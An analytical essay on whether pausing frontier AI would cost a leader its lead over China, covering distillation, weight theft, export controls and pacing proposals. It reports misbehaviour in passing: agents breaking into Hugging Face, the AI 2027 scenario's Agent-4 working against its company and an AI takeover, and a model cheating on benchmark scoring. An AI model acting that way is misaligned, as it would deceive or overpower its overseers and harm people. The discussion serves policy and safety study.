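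Distillation isn't the only way to reach that starting point either. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a pretrained model. This was less efficient and the result was a little odd, but it worked. (The author of *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* works at Zyphra, an AI developer that also distils other companies' models, so has some reason to play down the benefit.)

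Skills transfer best from one model to another when the first model's output shows them fully and a computer can check the result. Coding meets both conditions. American developers now hide their models' full reasoning, but customers still see the finished code and many of the steps that led to it, according to ChinaTalk.

Distillation helps less when the student is much smaller than its teacher, and it can't transfer what the teacher refuses to do. Some early users found K3 surprisingly weak at cyberattacks for a model so good at coding. One explanation is that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable, which refuses such tasks. Alternatively, Moonshot might have left them out of K3's training, or K3 might just be worse at complex reasoning. According to Interconnects, researchers have also seen many cases where training on a teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse.

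### How much the Chinese developers collected

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Anthropic made similar accusations against three companies on 23 February and against Alibaba in September. The table gives Anthropic's counts, which Interconnects and ChinaTalk report.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
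| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, use of tools and computers, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of tools |
| Alibaba | 151 million | software engineering, long tasks |

Interconnects estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Olmo 3, an open American model, was trained on about 20 billion tokens at the stage where such data is most useful, so Moonshot and MiniMax could have collected enough to improve their models meaningfully. DeepSeek's exchanges would come to less than 4 billion tokens, which Interconnects considers negligible. At the same rate, Alibaba's would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion, far more than the other three combined.

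These counts come from Anthropic, which wants the US government to act against distillation, and they measure what the followers collected rather than what they gained. A follower might discard most of what it collected. It might also have collected a lot from other American models, which Anthropic would not be able to see.

K3's behaviour is independent evidence that Moonshot used Claude's text. One user found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Jan Betley and colleagues found that K3, like Claude, gives a lower probability of an AI bubble bursting when the question is about investing in Anthropic. However, a model can pick up a teacher model's habits without getting most of its ability from that teacher, and some of Claude's writing is on the public web.

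The US government took up the complaint in April, when a White House memorandum described "industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities based mainly in China, according to CNAS (2026). The next month, Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) objected that Americans were treating a widely accepted industry technique as theft and a threat to national security. Fudan was not speaking for the accused companies, one of which, Moonshot, stresses new design and training methods in its own account of K3.

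For a leader considering a pause, whether followers could replace distillation matters more than whether it is legitimate. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* points out that American developers pay companies such as Scale and Surge for worked solutions written by human experts. China also has plenty of experts, and its developers distil mainly because it is much cheaper and easier than paying them. If they lost access to American models, they would therefore probably slow down while they built up a supply of expert solutions, and then recover some of their speed.

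### Other ways to follow

Followers can also learn from published research, or from knowing that something works. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Soon after OpenAI released o1, several companies built their own reasoning models, which still took engineering work, but they knew it was worth the money because o1 had worked.

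Later developers also need much less computing power to reach a level of capability that others have already reached. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* suggests that the requirement could fall 60-fold in a year. A critic replies that this result depends mainly on models such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used enormous computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so the next model to match them looked efficient by comparison. The true rate for a typical frontier model is probably lower, but a follower still saves a lot of computing power by waiting for a better method and skipping the failed experiments that led to it.

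Followers can buy some of what they use. Frontier developers pay high prices for the newest datasets and reinforcement learning environments, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later, according to ChinaTalk. Ideas also spread when researchers change jobs or gossip. Some come from Chinese developers, whose techniques American companies have sometimes adopted.

Theft could matter more than any of these, because someone who steals a model's weights doesn't need to train a student model. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) think that well-resourced attackers with state backing can already steal weights and that AI companies cannot stop them. A leader that pauses without securing its weights could lose its whole lead at once, even to a follower that was otherwise progressing very slowly.

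### Estimates of the lag without following

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank that wants tighter export controls on chips, has estimated how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories catch up. According to ChinaTalk, IFP finds that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, the Americans should be about 13 months ahead. IFP estimates that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months, relying partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on R1's answers.

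How much of the catch-up can be attributed to following the leader depends heavily on how computing power is converted into months. If every doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings of 3.25 months each, or an expected lead of 13 months. But in August 2026, Fist and colleagues, writing for IFP, put the American advantage at only about 10-fold, which at the same rate would give an expected lead of 10.8 months. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, so following would account for less than four months of catch-up, compared with six under the 16-fold figure.

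Fist and colleagues also give a figure of about seven months for distillation, close to IFP's later one, but they attribute it to "a US industry estimate", and American AI companies have an interest in making distillation look important. The R1 experiments are also a limited guide, because DeepSeek owned the teacher model and could use as much of its reasoning as it liked, while a company that distils a rival's closed model gets less. So 6.5 months looks too high for distillation alone, although all the ways of following a leader could still add up to that much.

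Combining the two sources, ChinaTalk estimates that China's lag of six to seven months would be 13 to 14 months without fast following. Its author suspects that both numbers are too low, partly because American developers hold back their best models for longer before release, which would add about two months to the real lead. That alone would raise the lag without fast following to 15 or 16 months. The author also thinks the other channels add to IFP's 6.5 months.

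Adding the months together assumes that Chinese developers would not find substitutes for what they lost. If they hired more experts or used their own models to write training data, they would fall back less than ChinaTalk estimates. Nobody has seen how Chinese AI develops without American models to follow, but new restrictions may provide a partial test. Anthropic says its latest safeguards seem to have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%. If that lasts and Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind at the end of 2027, distillation mattered less than IFP believes.

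*On Kimi K3* quotes a rough guess by Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher, at the breakdown of the model's unusually large benchmark gains. His guess seems to give distillation a smaller role.

| Source of K3's outsized benchmark gains | Share |
|---|---|
| Training aimed at benchmarks | 25% |
| Training aimed at common uses, with shallow generalisation | 20% |
| Cheating and exploiting flaws in the scoring | 20% |
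| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that Western developers did not already have | 10% |
| General ability that carries over to unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

Leech's 15% is a share of benchmark gains, while IFP's half is a share of the months of lag, so the two don't contradict each other. Leech guessed that 65% of the gains came from things that raise scores more than they raise useful ability. If what K3 learned from Claude was useful ability, distillation would account for 15 of the remaining 35 points, or 43%. But these are one person's quick guesses about one model. *America First* uses them to argue that slowing American AI would slow Chinese AI too, but admits that its argument is speculation.

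The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* claims that copying explains China's steady lag better than independent innovation does, with Chinese developers repeatedly copying an American model and releasing the result a few months later. But a constant disadvantage in computing power would also produce a constant lag, without any copying, if both countries' supplies grew at the same rate. The lag has not been very steady either, with Epoch AI's estimates ranging from 4 to 14 months.

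### What happens to the lead during a pause

None of these estimates shows how fast a follower would move if the leader stopped. They compare two lags, and going from one to the other takes time. If a follower lost all help and slowed to half speed while the leader carried on, its lag would take 13 months to grow from 6.5 months to 13.

Suppose, for illustration, that a leader is 6.5 months ahead and stops training for six months. If the follower keeps up its full speed, it makes six months of progress and the lead falls to 0.5 months. If it slows to half speed without a leader to follow, it makes three months of progress and the lead falls to 3.5 months. Had the leader kept training, it would still have been 6.5 months ahead, so the pause shortens its lead by six months in the first case and three in the second.

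The follower probably moves faster than half speed for the first few months of a pause, because the leader's existing models stay on sale and the follower can keep learning from them until it has nearly matched them. If it moves at full speed for three months and half speed for another three, the lead falls to two months.

A leader that withholds a finished model but keeps training is in a better position, because the follower can't learn from the newest model while the leader's own research continues. The table shows how the same 6.5-month lead changes if a leader that normally releases its models immediately withholds them for six months.

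| Lead after six months | Follower at full speed | Follower at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Leader stops training | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Leader withholds new models: best model on sale | 0.5 months | 3.5 months |
| Leader withholds new models: best internal model | 6.5 months | 9.5 months |

Customers get no new models whether the leader withholds them or stops building them, so it may lose as many customers either way. But if it withholds them, its best internal model stays 6.5 months ahead, or gets further ahead if the follower slows down. A state mainly worried about military power therefore loses much less by withholding than by stopping. Withholding also does less for safety, because the leader keeps building more capable models and its staff keep using them.

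All of this assumes that the whole frontier stops or withholds together. If Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese developers could learn from OpenAI's and Google's models and would hardly slow down. A lone developer should therefore expect results close to those in the full-speed column. It could still follow its American rivals by reading their papers, hiring their staff and buying the same training environments, though those rivals' terms of service forbid training competing models on their outputs. A government that slows every domestic developer at once has a better chance of slowing foreign followers too.

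### Whether a follower can learn to lead

A follower close to the frontier might not stay dependent on the leader. Epoch AI argues that a company needs its own innovations to pass the leader, but that catching up makes this easier. Moonshot has already designed new model components, and Chinese developers have excellent systems for reinforcement learning, according to Interconnects. A model distilled from another can also surpass it. Anthropic's smaller Sonnet model was once better than its larger Opus model, partly because the company had distilled Opus into it so well. MiniMax claims that one of its models helped with its own training.

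Thezvi doubts that Chinese developers could take the lead quickly, even if the United States fully paused, because moving from following to leading would be difficult and expensive. A leader has to run the experiments that fail, while a follower often sees only the ones that worked. With perhaps a tenth or a sixteenth of the computing power, Chinese developers can run fewer experiments. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect companies with less computing power to find better methods faster.

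The objection matters little if a leader that starts 6.5 months ahead pauses for six months, because even a follower at full speed would not quite reach the level where the leader stopped. It matters much more if the pause is longer. A follower that stayed at half speed would need 13 months to catch up, but one that took six months to learn to work alone and then returned to full speed would need only 9.5. After a twelve-month pause, a follower at full speed throughout would be 5.5 months ahead, while one at half speed would still be half a month behind.

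## The United States slows while China continues

If a government slows every AI developer in its country, none of them is left to maintain the country's lead. The United States has not tried this, and President Trump rejects the idea. Estimates of how much ground the United States would lose to China therefore rely on forecasts and on what happened to Chinese AI when American export controls cut its supply of chips.

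### Amodei's plan and its limit

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean continuing to train AI, but at a rate that gives companies time to make their models safe and lets outside evaluators confirm that they have. He gave two reasons for wanting this in September 2026. The first was that AI systems were helping to build their successors, which had made progress much faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of equally misaligned agents could take over the entire internet.

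His plan has three parts: evaluators inside each company, shared limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thinks it made little sense to call for a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now believes that even an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

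Democracies may not be able to slow AI development by a year or two without falling behind China. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* quotes Amodei's warning that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. If China keeps up its speed, every month of American delay takes a month off the lead. Amodei has since put that lead at 6 to 12 months at most, so a delay of that length by democracies alone would erase it. Delaying for a second year without falling behind would require China to slow down too, or a larger lead to begin with.

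Amodei therefore wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible". According to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, he asked policymakers not to sell advanced AI chips to China, to crack down on chip smuggling and to prevent unauthorised distillation. As of September, the Trump administration controlled exports of the most advanced chips, but it was open to selling China Nvidia's H200 and had not sanctioned companies that distilled American models on a large scale. Washington has reason to be careful because China can retaliate by restricting the rare earths used in missiles and drones.

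Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it felt able to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. A lead gives the country more time for safety only if it is willing to give up some of that lead, but American policy seems to be based on the assumption that a bigger lead is always better.

### The view that a Chinese lead would settle everything

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter". He spoke before Amodei's essay came out, and the Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was mainly addressing Americans who oppose new data centres. But he also ruled out a slowdown. "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*.

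In a direct reply to Amodei, Trump argued that the government already had enough power over AI companies and that more guardrails could make the country lose its lead, NDTV Profit's *'Traitors, Beware'* reports. In another post, quoted in Business Today's *'Don't kill the Golden Goose'*, he attributed the backlash against AI to America being so far ahead. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the lead at only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

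In terms of the payoff table, Bessent claims that S is extremely low and that China is very unlikely to hold back. Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins also implies that T is very high, since an America racing alone would win everything. If T is higher than R, the United States is in a prisoner's dilemma, and exactly how much it would lose by holding back makes no difference.

The administration sees some value in caution. In November, Bessent described a dialogue with China on "superintelligence" that would cover how to test advanced models before release and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But neither country has promised to slow down (ChinaTechNews, *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

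Bessent also warns of China pulling away, which would take much more than the United States losing part of its lead. If a slowdown cut the lead from eight months to three, China would still have to catch up, overtake the United States and keep gaining after the United States returned to full speed. His argument would apply to a modest slowdown only if a few months could decide the race, and whether they could depends partly on how quickly AI systems can improve themselves.

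### Why compute might matter more than months

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can slow down without losing its main advantage over China. By pacing, he means running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the computing power that companies spend on it, while still selling and using AI. He thinks America's main advantage is having about nine times as much computing power as China, which would take China years to match. The US lead in research is only a few months.

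Parrack argues that a steadier pace might be no slower overall if it avoided accidents, which have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. At the highest rate implied by the two pauses in August and September, OpenAI would lose 100 days of frontier training a year and make about 73% of the progress it could have made without interruptions. A steady pace would match that only if it prevented every pause and was at most 27% slower than full speed. This rough estimate suggests that only a small slowdown could make up for the time it takes. Slower research also might not prevent every accident, since some came from badly secured test environments.

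Pacing would also give American companies time to protect their models from theft. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal it overnight, and he doesn't think the companies are on track to stop a state from doing so.

More compute speeds up research by letting a company run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. Doubling compute less than doubles research speed, because some research has to happen in sequence. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart and might therefore do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. That is close to the square root of 3.5, which is 1.87. The table therefore uses the square root of compute to estimate research speed for an American laboratory that gives up some of its compute.

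| Share of its compute the American laboratory uses | Compute relative to Chinese counterpart | Research speed relative to Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 57% | 2 times | 1.4 times |
| 29% | equal | equal |

So the laboratory could move 43% of its research compute to safety and security and still do research faster than its Chinese counterpart. But matching China's research speed would not be enough to preserve the American lead. If American laboratories were 1.9 times as fast and neither side learned from the other, China would fall almost six months further behind every year. That hasn't happened, so either compute matters less than Parrack thinks or Chinese developers get nearly half of their progress by following American ones. In the second case, Chinese developers would keep catching up with American laboratories that slowed to the same research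 speed, at least until there was little left to copy.

Parrack finally argues that the United States would keep an advantage even if the two countries' models were equally good, because it could run about nine times as many of them. He imagines several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker, with plenty left for the rest of the economy. If China spent half of its 1 unit of compute on research and the United States matched that amount from its 9 units, the United States would have 8.5 units left for other uses, 17 times China's 0.5. This assumes that the United States matches China's research compute only once. If four American companies each matched it separately, 7 units would be left and the ratio would be 14.

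These ratios also assume that each country needs the same compute for a given task. If Chinese models needed half as much, the ninefold advantage in AI workers would fall to 4.5-fold. That would still be very large, but quantity may not make up for quality in every kind of work. For example, nine weaker models searching a program for security flaws might all miss a flaw that one stronger model finds.

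### Pooled compute, failed controls and an accidental loss

Parrack considers three ways the argument could fail. One is that China might combine its laboratories' compute while American companies kept competing with each other. Four Chinese laboratories together would have slightly more compute than a single American laboratory with 3.5 times as much as each of them. American companies might not be able to do the same, since Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.

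Parrack calculates that if China put half its compute into research, each frontier American laboratory could match that effort with a small fraction of its own compute, but the fraction depends on the laboratory's size. A laboratory with a fifth of America's compute would have 1.8 times as much as all of China and could match the Chinese effort with 28% of it. One with a tenth would need 56%. So if China pooled its compute, only the largest American developers could slow down a lot and still keep up.

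Export controls could also fail while the United States was holding back. If China doubled its compute, the national ratio would fall to 4.5 to 1, and a leading American laboratory's advantage in research speed would fall from 1.9 to about 1.3. But China would get those chips whether or not the United States had slowed down, so failed controls would lower both P and S. Only the extra harm from having also slowed down is attributable to restraint.

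The remaining danger is that China pulls ahead before the US government notices. The AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if Chinese dominance became imminent. American companies would still have their chips and staff, which would help. But outsiders mainly see the models that Chinese companies release, and China could keep its best ones secret. A frontier training run also takes weeks or months, so returning to full speed would not restore the lead at once. The United States would therefore need to end its slowdown well before it lost its lead.

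### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk brings together proposals by Parrack, the AI Futures Project and Anton Leicht of Carnegie, and examines what Chinese laboratories would do if the United States slowed down. It compares two policies. One limits what companies can use for research, such as compute or AI assistants. The other lets companies keep building models but has them test the models for longer before release. It concludes that limits on research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it, while longer testing before release would probably preserve the true lead and might widen it.

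Limits on research delay progress less than one might expect because each further step in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. At the Institute for Progress' rate, each halving of compute causes a delay of 3.25 months. The table starts from an American lead of 8.5 months, the middle of ChinaTalk's range after adjusting for delayed American releases, and assumes that China continues at its current pace.

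| Cut in research compute | Ground lost | Lead left |
|---|---|---|
| By half | 3.3 months | 5.3 months |
| From 64% of all compute to 15% | 6.8 months | 1.7 months |
| From 64% of all compute to 10% | 8.7 months | about zero |

The two larger cuts are based on proposals from the AI Futures Project. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a company that spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research, and proposes a cap of 15%. An earlier proposal from the same group would require companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for capabilities research, though the group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% would.

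The table probably understates the loss from a long slowdown because it counts the cut as a single step back, after which the company advances at its old rate. A company that runs fewer experiments finds fewer improvements to its methods, and this loss grows over time. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by a year. That could use up the entire American lead. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at 4 to 8 months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up even if the United States stopped completely, because China would have less to copy.

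The AI Futures Project has also suggested that companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This would barely slow research if AI systems contribute little to it, so even people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself quickly might accept the rule. If the systems contribute a lot, the rule would slow research much more, which would do the most for safety but also give the greatest advantage to a foreign rival without such a rule.

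Larsen and Dean think a year's delay would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting. To illustrate what the United States might achieve by slowing down alone, the AI Futures Project supposes that racing at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover and that careful regulation could reduce this to around 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. The group is very unsure of these numbers, but if they were right, S would probably be higher than P, and the United States would do better to slow down even if China never did.

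### Longer holds before release

ChinaTalk gives the example of American companies holding back every new model for an extra six months. If following the Americans is worth about six months of progress to Chinese laboratories, the delay would deprive those laboratories of six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might therefore change little, even though customers would wait longer for American models.

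The hold might widen the true lead if American research continued at full speed. If Chinese models stay a fixed distance behind the best American model on sale, a six-month hold will delay them by six months too, and a true lead of 8.5 months will grow to 14.5. But ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American models at all, so a hold much longer than six months would probably gain the United States little more.

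This argument depends on American companies keeping their unreleased models secure. If spies stole a model in the second month of a hold, China would have it four months before American customers did. Holding back a release also does less for safety than slowing research would.

### What the companies would lose

ChinaTalk predicts that American companies would lose some revenue under either policy, but not necessarily to Chinese laboratories. Many customers might keep using the American models they already had or postpone new projects.

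China's six leading AI companies have about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. If they doubled their revenue by taking business only from those two, at the same prices, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose about 10% of their sales. But Chinese models are cheaper. In the British government's cyber tests, an American model cost about two and a half times as much per task as the Chinese model GLM-5.2. At that price difference, the same growth in Chinese revenue could replace about 25% of OpenAI and Anthropic's sales.

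Limits on research might raise revenue at first. In Larsen and Dean's example, moving compute out of research raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. OpenAI could have used the extra compute in September, when it turned away new subscribers to its most expensive plan because it was short of capacity. But if every company expanded at once, prices would probably fall. Later, the companies would also lose sales because their next models would be worse than they would have been without the limits.

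A longer hold wouldn't free research compute for customers, so it might cost the companies more in the short run while preserving more of the national lead. The United States could prefer a hold for security reasons even if its AI companies preferred limits on research.

### Export controls as imposed restraint

American export controls offer a rough test of these predictions because they have already slowed one side. Since 2022 they have limited China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, though China didn't choose to hold back.

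By May 2025 the United States had 77% of total compute capacity and China had 12%, a ratio of about 6:1, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). Later estimates range from 9:1 to 16:1, though they don't all count the same chips. Export controls explain only part of the gap. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says China has no equivalent of the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending on data centres.

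China has also obtained chips despite the controls. Heim reports in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a front company. This gave China about as much computing power as 1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. Nvidia also sold China slightly modified chips that complied with the original rules, and DeepSeek used them.

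Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to overseas data centres that rent more than a small amount of compute to Chinese companies. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that China rents about a third of the compute it can use to train its most advanced models. It also estimates that, for each 10% of this rented compute that the rule stops, China's frontier compute would be delayed by a little more than a month as of the end of 2028. A six-month delay would therefore require the rule to stop more than half of the rented compute, and exemptions and smuggling could keep the reduction well below that.

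But a delay in compute need not delay Chinese models by as much. According to 80,000 Hours, China trailed by only six and a half months in late 2026, despite having far less compute. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War* claims that the gap had fallen from more than a year to two or three months despite the controls, though most measurements put it higher. Heim himself expected China to match American models during 2025, but if it did, it did not do so for long. These figures show that a country can have several times less compute without falling several years behind, but they do not show what the lag would have been without the controls.

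Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A company with a few production lines can still make an excellent product, but it can't make large quantities or sell it everywhere. Chinese laboratories can also put their best chips into one training run, but they have less compute left for serving customers and trying many ideas at once. RAND adds that China has less compute for selling AI services abroad, so the controls may have reduced its sales and influence more than the quality of its best models.

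Under the export controls, China kept its research going but lost much of its capacity to deploy AI. Most pacing proposals would do nearly the opposite to the United States, cutting its research while it kept deploying. The United States would therefore lose more of its lead over China and less in current sales. China could also make up for some of its missing compute by copying the leader, which the United States could not do as easily while ahead. The effects of the export controls on China probably understate how much of its lead the United States would lose from an equally large cut in research compute.

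### What it means to be ahead

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it needs to lead in, by how much and for how long. He points out that a slightly better model does not by itself produce military domination, which also depends on manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. Much of the debate nonetheless treats AI leadership as a single number, usually the gap between the best models.

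The Cipher Brief argues that the country that spreads AI through its economy fastest will gain more than the one that builds the best model first. It says China is probably ahead in adoption, partly because its models are cheap and companies elsewhere can build on them. If that is right, a few months' delay at the frontier would harm the United States less than slow adoption at home. Parrack also stresses deployment but thinks America has the advantage, since it can run more AI. Both could be right, because a country with plenty of chips may still be slow to find uses for them.

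Some supposed Chinese advantages seem to matter less in a short slowdown. Qian notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but lacks the advanced chips to turn the extra power into useful compute. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025. A year of slower American research would not remove either constraint on China, though it might make researchers slightly more likely to leave American institutions, because they like to work where the best models are.

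Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American technology companies have used the threat from China to argue for looser regulation and government contracts. The threat may still be real, but the companies' interest in it is a reason to check their claims about how close behind China is. Anthropic has an interest too, since the chip and distillation controls that Amodei wants would hurt its Chinese competitors.

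### How China might respond

Bessent's prediction that China won't pause is plausible, but China might not be able to speed up much. Its laboratories are already short of chips. They could move compute from serving customers to research, and by Parrack's square-root rule, doubling the compute for research would make research about 1.4 times as fast. Chinese companies would lose revenue, though the state could compensate them. China could also slow down unintentionally, because American laboratories would be producing less for it to copy.

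China might also slow down. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow American regulation because it also wants AI to be safe. So far, however, Chinese officials have reacted badly to Amodei's plan, mostly because of the restrictions that go with it. The foreign ministry rejected attempts to curb China's technological development, and the state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of a "Cold War" mentality, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Says US Already Has The Power To Rein In AI Firms*. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said China would never allow any country to dominate AI.

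These reactions point to a conflict within Amodei's plan. The larger the American lead, the longer the United States can slow down alone without falling behind, but the measures that protect the lead could make China less willing to slow down too. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and wants the United States to encourage a mutual deal by threatening to throttle China's AI development. Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race* argues instead that China is much more likely to cooperate if the United States is comfortably ahead. Anthropic takes a similar view in its scenarios for 2028, in which safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if America has defended its compute advantage.

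Both views could be partly true. A trailing country has more to gain from an agreement that slows the leader, but it will resist one that keeps it behind. The United States might have a better chance of reaching an agreement if it offered to let the gap narrow in return for limits it can verify. That offer would be hard to win support for in Washington if, as Qian suspects, no lead ever feels large enough.

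China may soon face a similar decision. A co-founder of Z.ai predicted in June that the country would have a model as capable as Claude Mythos before the end of 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The White House responded to Claude Mythos by creating what amounted to an approval system for frontier models. If Beijing also restricted such a model, that would suggest China will sometimes accept delays for its own safety without any agreement. It would not show that China would slow its research, since a government can keep a dangerous model from the public and still use it to build the next one.

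## The claim that a lead of months could be decisive

A developer or state can hope to recover most of the losses described so far. Anthropic recovered its revenue, and a country that lets its lead shrink can speed up again. But if AI systems start to improve AI very quickly, whoever is a few months ahead then might stay ahead for good. Even a short pause just before that point could therefore leave a developer or state permanently behind.

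The usual term for this kind of lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). An actor has one if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner applied the idea to the race with China in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that automated researchers could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less, and that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military edge over Iraq in 1991.

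A lead of months is decisive only if several things happen in turn. AI has to automate AI research and speed up progress. The faster progress has to turn a small lead in time into a large lead in capability, and the leader has to turn that into lasting military or economic dominance. If any of these steps fails, an actor that fell behind can still recover.

### The two endings of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) works through the steps month by month in a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. It expresses the effect of AI on research as a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI.

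| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's multiplier |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027 | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027 | 50 |

The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which the authors credit with about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

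In the scenario, China is about six months behind in mid-2026. It steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model in February 2027 but lacks the chips to make full use of them. By August, China's DeepCent is two months behind, with AI multiplying its rate of algorithmic progress by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain. If those rates lasted for a month, OpenBrain would make 25 months' worth of progress and DeepCent 10, widening the gap by 15. But DeepCent would still be about two months behind in calendar time, because OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 two months earlier.

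In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that its newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The evidence is circumstantial, and a pause "could hand the AI lead to China, and with it, control over the future". The story then splits into two versions.

In *AI 2027*'s race ending, OpenBrain continues development, and the United States does not fall behind but loses control of its AI. By 2029 the United States and China have reached a peace agreement that is really a bargain between their superintelligences, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. A decisive advantage is worth nothing to a country that doesn't control the AI providing it. In this story, the outcome when both countries race (P) is about as bad as the outcome for a country that holds back alone (S) could be.

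In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 to hold back. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had sped up research 70-fold, and builds a safer model that speeds it up only 20-fold. By December DeepCent has caught up. But the president has meanwhile forced five trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which now has five times as much as DeepCent. By February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again, with AI that speeds up research 200-fold, compared with 150-fold for DeepCent.

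Even in this scenario, a leader that slows down alone loses its lead for only a few months. The recovery depends on a government taking over much of its own AI industry, and on a rival considering war but not starting one. A single company could not plan on either. The authors wrote the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome, so it is not evidence that a leader would usually regain a lost lead. The rest of the scenario doesn't show that AI will progress this fast either. When the authors published it, they considered 2027 the most likely year for such AI, but their median estimates were later.

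### How a lead in time becomes a lead in capability

If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months makes the leader more capable by a factor of

$$2^{L/D}$$

The table gives this factor for three leads.

| Doubling time | Six-week lead | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| Two months | 1.6 | 2.8 | 8 |
| One month | 2.6 | 8 | 64 |

Anthropic says that time horizons, the length of tasks models can complete, double roughly every four months. But a model that can complete eight-hour tasks is not eight times as powerful as one that can complete one-hour tasks, in any military or economic sense. It might be able to do something important that the weaker model can't do at all, or the difference might not matter for the job.

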